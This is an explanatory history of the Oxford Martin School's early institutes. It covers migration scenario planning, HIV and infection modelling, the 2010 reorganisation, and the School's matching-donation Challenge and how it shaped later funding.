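The institute specialised in migration within Africa, which was a good place to correct the bias. It wanted African researchers to help shape the theory of migration as well as supply data for it. In November 2010 it held its third African Migrations Workshop, in Dakar, Senegal, on what African research could contribute to that theory. The same year, one of its researchers, Emanuela Paoletti, published a book on the balance of power between countries that send migrants and countries that receive them.

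The institute was also looking for a better way to think about future migration, and in 2009 the aircraft maker Boeing gave it more than £130,000 for a project called Global Migration Futures. The James Martin 21st Century School said the project would study how social, economic, political, demographic and environmental changes might affect migration.

Long-range migration forecasts are unreliable because these causes are hard to predict and influence one another. In July 2010 National Geographic reported on computer models that predicted a massive rise in Mexican immigration over the next 50 to 60 years because of climate change. Goldin, the School's director, publicly debated how accurate such forecasts could be.

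The institute's alternative was to build scenarios, which are accounts of several plausible futures. For example, a hypothetical North African country might grow richer or stay poor, and its European neighbours might need more workers or fewer. Combining the two uncertainties gives four futures. In one, the country prospers while Europe runs short of workers, and more people may leave because they can now afford the journey. In another, the country prospers while Europe needs fewer workers, so the country may start to attract migrants itself. A planner can then look for policies that would work tolerably well in all four.

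Scenarios are harder to prove wrong than forecasts because, unless someone attaches probabilities to them, no outcome clearly counts against them. This is a drawback as well as an advantage. Scenarios are useful because they make planners notice possibilities they would otherwise have missed. By 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School, governments, universities and charities in Europe, North Africa, the Horn of Africa and the Pacific had adopted the institute's method.

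In 2010 the Leverhulme Trust awarded the institute £1.74 million, about 13 times the Boeing grant, to lead research on the impact of diasporas, communities that live abroad but keep ties to their place of origin. The institute also built databases of migration flows and policies, and helped create a master's degree in migration studies at Oxford.

By 2015 the School counted the International Migration Institute among the projects that had become independent research centres within the university. Hein de Haas, one of its two directors, left that year for a chair in sociology at the University of Amsterdam. The other, Oliver Bakewell, remained in Oxford.

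### The Institute for Emerging Infections

Angela McLean, a mathematical biologist, and Rodney Phillips, a professor of medicine, led a group of biologists, mathematicians and doctors. They wanted to know how fast a virus adapts to people after it arrives from another species. An animal virus that infects a few people may die out, but it can cause an epidemic if it adapts well enough to spread from person to person.

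The infection institute's researchers studied viruses already established in people to learn what a new one might do. HIV was especially useful because it came from animals, changes quickly and stays in the body for years. The institute had an archive of samples from people with HIV and used mathematical models to work out how infections evolve and spread.

A simple calculation shows why the two go together. The immune system attacks cells in which it recognises pieces of HIV. A mutation can disguise one of these pieces, and the mutant then begins to replace the original virus. Let x be the mutant's share of the virus in a patient's blood. If the mutant has a steady advantage, its odds against the original, x/(1 − x), grow at a constant rate r:

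r = ln(later odds ÷ earlier odds) ÷ days between samples

In an invented example, suppose the mutant makes up 10 per cent of the virus in one sample and 90 per cent in another taken 200 days later. Its odds have risen from 1/9 to 9, a factor of 81, so r is about 0.022, or 2.2 per cent a day. Two samples from the same patient are enough to estimate the mutant's net advantage, which is its benefit under the immune response minus any harm the mutation does to the virus. The real process is messier because the immune response changes and several mutants may compete, so researchers need many samples and better models.

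In the School's ten-year report, McLean said the institute's successes included calculating how fast HIV escapes immunity. She also credited the team with discovering that HIV is evolving to be less deadly. The virus is still harmful, and about 35 million people were living with it at the end of 2013.

In October 2010 the Oxford Martin School reported that Phillips and his team had found the first evidence from a human subject that B-cells, the blood cells that make antibodies, help to contain HIV. The School suggested that the finding might help in designing vaccines, many of which work by prompting the body to make antibodies.

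The institute also worked on influenza. Early in 2009 one of its researchers, Nim Pathy, gave evidence to the House of Lords Select Committee on Science and Technology. He explained how pandemic strains evolve and described patterns of infection that might serve as warning signs in the weeks or months before an outbreak. The H1N1 swine flu pandemic began that spring.

In the summer of 2010 the institute and the School's new biodiversity institute presented an exhibit at the Royal Society on viruses that pass from wild animals to people. It attracted more than 5,000 visitors.

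The School gave the team more funding in 2012 to study how best to treat long-lasting HIV and hepatitis C infections. By 2015 a hepatitis C vaccine had completed a phase I trial, the first stage of testing in people, which mainly checks safety. Phillips stepped down that year and John Frater joined McLean as director. McLean also joined Savulescu in directing the programme on collective responsibility for infectious disease.

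## Which institutes survived the 2010 reorganisation

Seven of the ten founding institutes were still members of the School at the end of 2010. The School's funding for the other three had ended before the reorganisation. The Environmental Change Institute carried on after the School stopped paying for its climate policy group, the World Education Institute closed, and e-Horizons finished with a book.

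### The three that dropped out

From 2005 to 2008 the School paid for a programme on climate policy at the Environmental Change Institute, which Diana Liverman directed. The institute as a whole studies how and why the environment is changing and what governments, businesses and social initiatives can do about it, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Environmental Change Institute*. The University of Oxford's *Institute for Science and Ethics* lists a 2007 conference on the ethics of carbon markets that the institute held with Savulescu's programme.

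In March 2009 more than 2,500 climate experts met in Copenhagen to summarise the science ahead of talks on a new treaty. Liverman gave a keynote, and eight current and former James Martin Fellows took part. They discussed companies and local governments that had gone much further than international rules required, as well as the influence of individuals and the media. Jimin Zhao, a James Martin Fellow at the institute, had won £350,000 from the Foreign Office to study how China could move to a low-carbon economy. That was probably more than the School had paid the climate group in a year, so the end of School funding may not have done much damage.

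The James Martin 21st Century School still listed the Environmental Change Institute as a member in a March 2009 newsletter, the year after funding for the climate group stopped. This was probably because the School had funded the Oxford Centre for Tropical Forests, a network of researchers, charities and businesses based at the institute, since 2008. A diagram in the same newsletter combined the two as "Environmental Change & Forests". By the summer of 2010 the list included the forest centre but not the institute. The Environmental Change Institute still exists as a unit of Oxford's School of Geography and the Environment.

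Under Tom Benson and Angus Hawkins, the World Education Institute was meant, despite its name, to develop and coordinate research across the School as well as organise education and outreach for leaders in government, business and the voluntary sector, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The World Education Institute*. This overlapped with the work of Rayner's institute and of Goldin, which may help to explain why the World Education Institute closed in Oxford in 2007, though the School gives no reason.

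The idea behind the institute developed into the World Leadership Corps, a programme to train volunteers and send them to developing countries as preparation for leadership. Hawkins continued related work in Oxford's Department for Continuing Education. The Oxford Martin School's ten-year report dates the institute's funding to 2008, a year after it closed, probably because its three-year term ran out then.

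e-Horizons, led by William Dutton and Paul Jeffreys, began in October 2005. It set out to assess competing visions of the future of media and computing, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *The e-Horizons Institute*. Its method was to look at how scientists and scholars were using the newest technology, and to treat this as a preview of everyday life. The World Wide Web is a good example of why this might work, since it began as a way for physicists to share information. But researchers also use plenty of specialised tools that nobody else ever wants, so the method is better at suggesting possibilities than at picking winners.

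The project ended in 2009 with *World Wide Research*, a book on how digital technology was changing the sciences and humanities, according to the Oxford Martin School's *e-Horizons Project*. Martin helped to launch the book in 2010, according to the School's *News*. e-Horizons had received four years of School funding instead of the usual three, but it was missing from the March 2009 list of members, perhaps because the School already considered it finished.

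### The 2008 intake

The School began funding seven more institutes in 2008. They worked on oceans, tropical forests, low-carbon transport, stem cells, medical uses of nanotechnology, cancer treatment with beams of charged particles, and the ethics and law of armed conflict. All but the last were mainly in natural science, medicine or engineering, whereas most of the founding institutes were in philosophy or the social sciences. In early 2009, for example, Yadvinder Malhi of the forest centre led a study that concluded the Amazon was likely to become more seasonally dry and therefore more vulnerable to fire.

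### The Challenge

The next expansion depended on other donors. On 12 March 2009, during the financial crisis, Martin launched the Challenge, his offer to match up to $50 million of new donations dollar for dollar. He later recalled that "people thought I was nuts". Donors had a year to give at least $1 million each. Half of Martin's matching money would go to the project the donor had chosen and half to the School.

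Suppose a donor gave $1 million to a project on vaccines. Martin would add another $1 million, split equally between the project and the School. The project would then have $1.5 million, 50 per cent more than the donor gave. The School could spend its $500,000, which no outside donor had tied to a subject, on starting other research, taking up new opportunities and reaching policy makers.

In 2010, $1.5 million was worth about £1 million, so even a project with the smallest permitted gift had more than the roughly £600,000 that a founding institute may have received over its first three years.

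The first eligible donation was a pledge of nearly £1 million for a programme on the future of cities. The Institute for Science, Innovation and Society and the Environmental Change Institute were to lead it, with help from the Oxford Institute of Ageing. One of these institutes had its School funding for climate policy end in 2008, a year before it helped to start this first Challenge project.

The School received over 35 applications for matching money and chose 19. Newman (2010) reports in *Future-proofing costs, but Oxford can cover it* that about 30 donors, including the financiers George Soros and Adrian Beecroft, had contributed by the deadline. Their gifts averaged about $1.7 million.

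If the 19 projects received all $50 million of the donors' money and half of Martin's, they would have shared $75 million, or nearly $4 million each. That is about £50 million, but the School says it invested only that much in all its research teams in its first ten years, so some of the Challenge money probably went into endowments or was still unspent in 2015.

In 2005 a research group had to persuade Martin or the university to bring its subject into the School. Under the Challenge, it also needed an outside donor. This gave the School a second opinion on each project from someone willing to pay for it, but subjects that appealed to few rich donors were at a disadvantage.

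By the summer of 2010 the James Martin 21st Century School counted 15 of the 19 projects as new institutes or programmes. One of these, on nuclear and energy materials, was not entirely new, since the School had already listed a professorship and programme in energy materials the year before. The other four were projects inside existing institutes. One of them paid for new researchers and laboratory facilities at the Oxford Stem Cell Institute, and three went to founding institutes:

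- The Oxford Institute of Ageing would study how changes in population and in the environment affect each other over the next 50 years.
- The International Migration Institute would use data and scenarios to work out how patterns of migration might develop.
- The Institute for Emerging Infections would look for links between biodiversity and infectious disease, and use them to advise people who plan cities, manage wildlife or work in public health.

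### Thirty members under four themes

Goldin now had many more programmes, which he sorted into four themes: health and medicine, energy and environment, technology and society, and ethics and governance. The themes were not binding, and he described them mainly as ways into the School's research. The School took its shorter name over the summer and relaunched in September at the Royal Society in London.

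At the end of 2010 the Oxford Martin School had 30 institutes and programmes. Seven were founding institutes, seven came from the 2008 intake and 15 came from the Challenge. The other was Future Technologies, a new programme under Bostrom.

Energy and environment was the largest theme, with ten members, though none was a founding institute. The School was therefore still interested in climate change when it stopped funding Liverman's group. Ethics and governance was the smallest theme, with four members before Bostrom's new programme joined the School. Its only addition from the Challenge was the Programme on Mind and Machine. Most of that programme's work was neuroscience, on ways of observing and controlling brain cells, but it also studied the ethics.

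The table follows the ten founding institutes from the end of 2010 to the present. The last column combines the School's December 2025 list of current programmes with its July 2026 list of former ones.

| Founding institute | End of 2010 | School funding ended | School's website |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Policy Group, Environmental Change Institute | Not a member | 2008 | Former |
| World Education Institute | Closed | 2008 | Former |
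| e-Horizons Institute | Finished | 2009 | Former |
| Institute for the Future of the Mind | Member | 2011 | Former |
| Future of Humanity Institute | Member | 2012 | Former |
| Programme on the Ethics of the New Biosciences | Member, as the Institute for Science and Ethics | 2012 | Former |
| International Migration Institute | Member | 2015 | Former |
| Institute for Emerging Infections | Member | 2015 | Former |
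| Oxford Institute of Ageing | Member | Still funded in 2015 | Current, as the Oxford Institute of Population Ageing |
| Institute for Science, Innovation and Society | Member | Still funded in 2015 | Current |

The School's pages conflict on two of these institutes. The Oxford Martin School's *Institute for Emerging Infections* gives that institute's founding date as 2011, which cannot be right because the School listed it as a member in March 2009. The date may refer to later work on chronic viral infections, which the School counts as part of the same institute.

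The other disagreement is over when the Future of Humanity Institute's direct funding ended. The Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* and the ten-year report both give 2012, but the School's *£13.3m boost for Oxford’s Future of Humanity Institute* (2018) gives 2015. Bostrom's second programme probably explains the difference.

### Bostrom's second programme

The Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology, listed in 2010 as Future Technologies, received School money from 2011 to 2015. According to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on the Impacts of Future Technology*, it aimed to predict where powerful new technologies might lead over the next thirty to fifty years and to work out how society should prepare. It studied machine superintelligence in detail, and human enhancement, synthetic biology and surveillance more broadly.

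The Future of Humanity Institute formally lost its School funding in 2012. The School counts *Superintelligence*, by the institute's director, Nick Bostrom, among the programme's results, and it therefore kept funding his work on AI after that.

Another result was "The Future of Employment", by Carl Frey and the machine-learning specialist Maike Osborne. The paper estimated that 47 per cent of American jobs might be at risk of automation over the next two decades. The figure referred to jobs that machines might become able to do, though newspapers often treated it as a forecast of unemployment. Whether employers replace people also depends on wages, the cost of the machines and the law. In 2015 the School gave Frey and Osborne their own programme on technology and employment.

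### Challenge projects and later funding

Four of the seven surviving institutes still had School funding in 2015, and all four were involved in the Challenge. Ageing, Migration and Emerging Infections had each won a project, and the Institute for Science, Innovation and Society hosted the programme on cities. The other three, led by Bostrom, Savulescu and Greenfield, had no Challenge project, and their School funding ended in 2011 or 2012.

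If the two things were unrelated, the chance of this match would be 1 in 35, or about 3 per cent, since there are 35 ways to choose four institutes out of seven. The evidence is weaker than that figure makes it look, because seven cases are very few, and anyone who compares them in enough ways will probably find something that separates the four from the three.

The pattern also depends on counting institutes instead of people. Savulescu was one of the directors of the Oxford Geoengineering Programme, a Challenge project. If his role counted as participation by the Institute for Science and Ethics, the match would no longer be perfect. Bostrom's second programme poses a similar problem, since he kept School funding until 2015 without a Challenge project.

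There is a simpler explanation for two of the four institutes, Migration and Emerging Infections. The School funded both until 2015, perhaps largely because their Challenge projects had not finished. Several Challenge grants ran for about five years. The vaccines grant, for example, began in 2010 and ended in September 2015, according to the Oxford Martin School's *The Oxford Martin Programme on Vaccines*. If unfinished projects were the main reason, the pattern is weak evidence of how the School judged the institutes themselves.

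The other two had further advantages. The Institute for Science, Innovation and Society had always been exempt from the three-year limit, and by 2015 Rayner had also helped direct School programmes on cities, geoengineering and natural resources. The Oxford Institute of Population Ageing had a foundation to pay for its directorship, and in 2015 it was involved in three projects linked to the School.

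Outside money may have mattered more generally. When the European Research Council gave Hein de Haas a grant to study migration policy, the School added a matching grant that let his team expand its databases, according to the International Migration Institute's *Five-year programme 2010–2014*. The School also matched the institute's share of a grant from a group of European research funders, so it was still applying the principle of the Challenge on a smaller scale.

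### What the School asked for

The School's published conditions do not show why it renewed some institutes and not others. In 2015 it required research to be of the highest quality, address a problem of global scale, have a real effect outside universities, and be impossible without the School's support. These conditions applied to funding in general, and the School did not set out a separate test for renewal.

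The last condition makes renewal awkward, because an institute that attracts other funders no longer needs the School. Goldin described the School as a "kickstarter" for new research and was pleased that many programmes had become independently funded institutes, so the end of School funding could be a sign of success. This description fits the Future of Humanity Institute reasonably well, since other donors took over its funding and it grew much larger before it closed in 2024. Greenfield also continued her research, through her company.

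The International Migration Institute closed as a research group at the Oxford Department of International Development in September 2017, as the department announced in *International Migration Institute closes*. Its School funding had ended only two years earlier, but de Haas's departure for Amsterdam may have mattered as much as the loss of money.

Most of the later members, like most of the founding institutes, are now former programmes. In July 2026 the Oxford Martin School's *Former Programmes* list included eight of the ten founding institutes, all seven from the 2008 intake and 14 of the 15 new programmes from the Challenge. The fifteenth, the Institute for Economic Modelling, no longer appeared under that name on either the former or the current list. In December 2025 the School still listed the other two founding institutes as current programmes, alongside much newer work on subjects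 such as AI governance, pandemic genomics and the wildlife trade.
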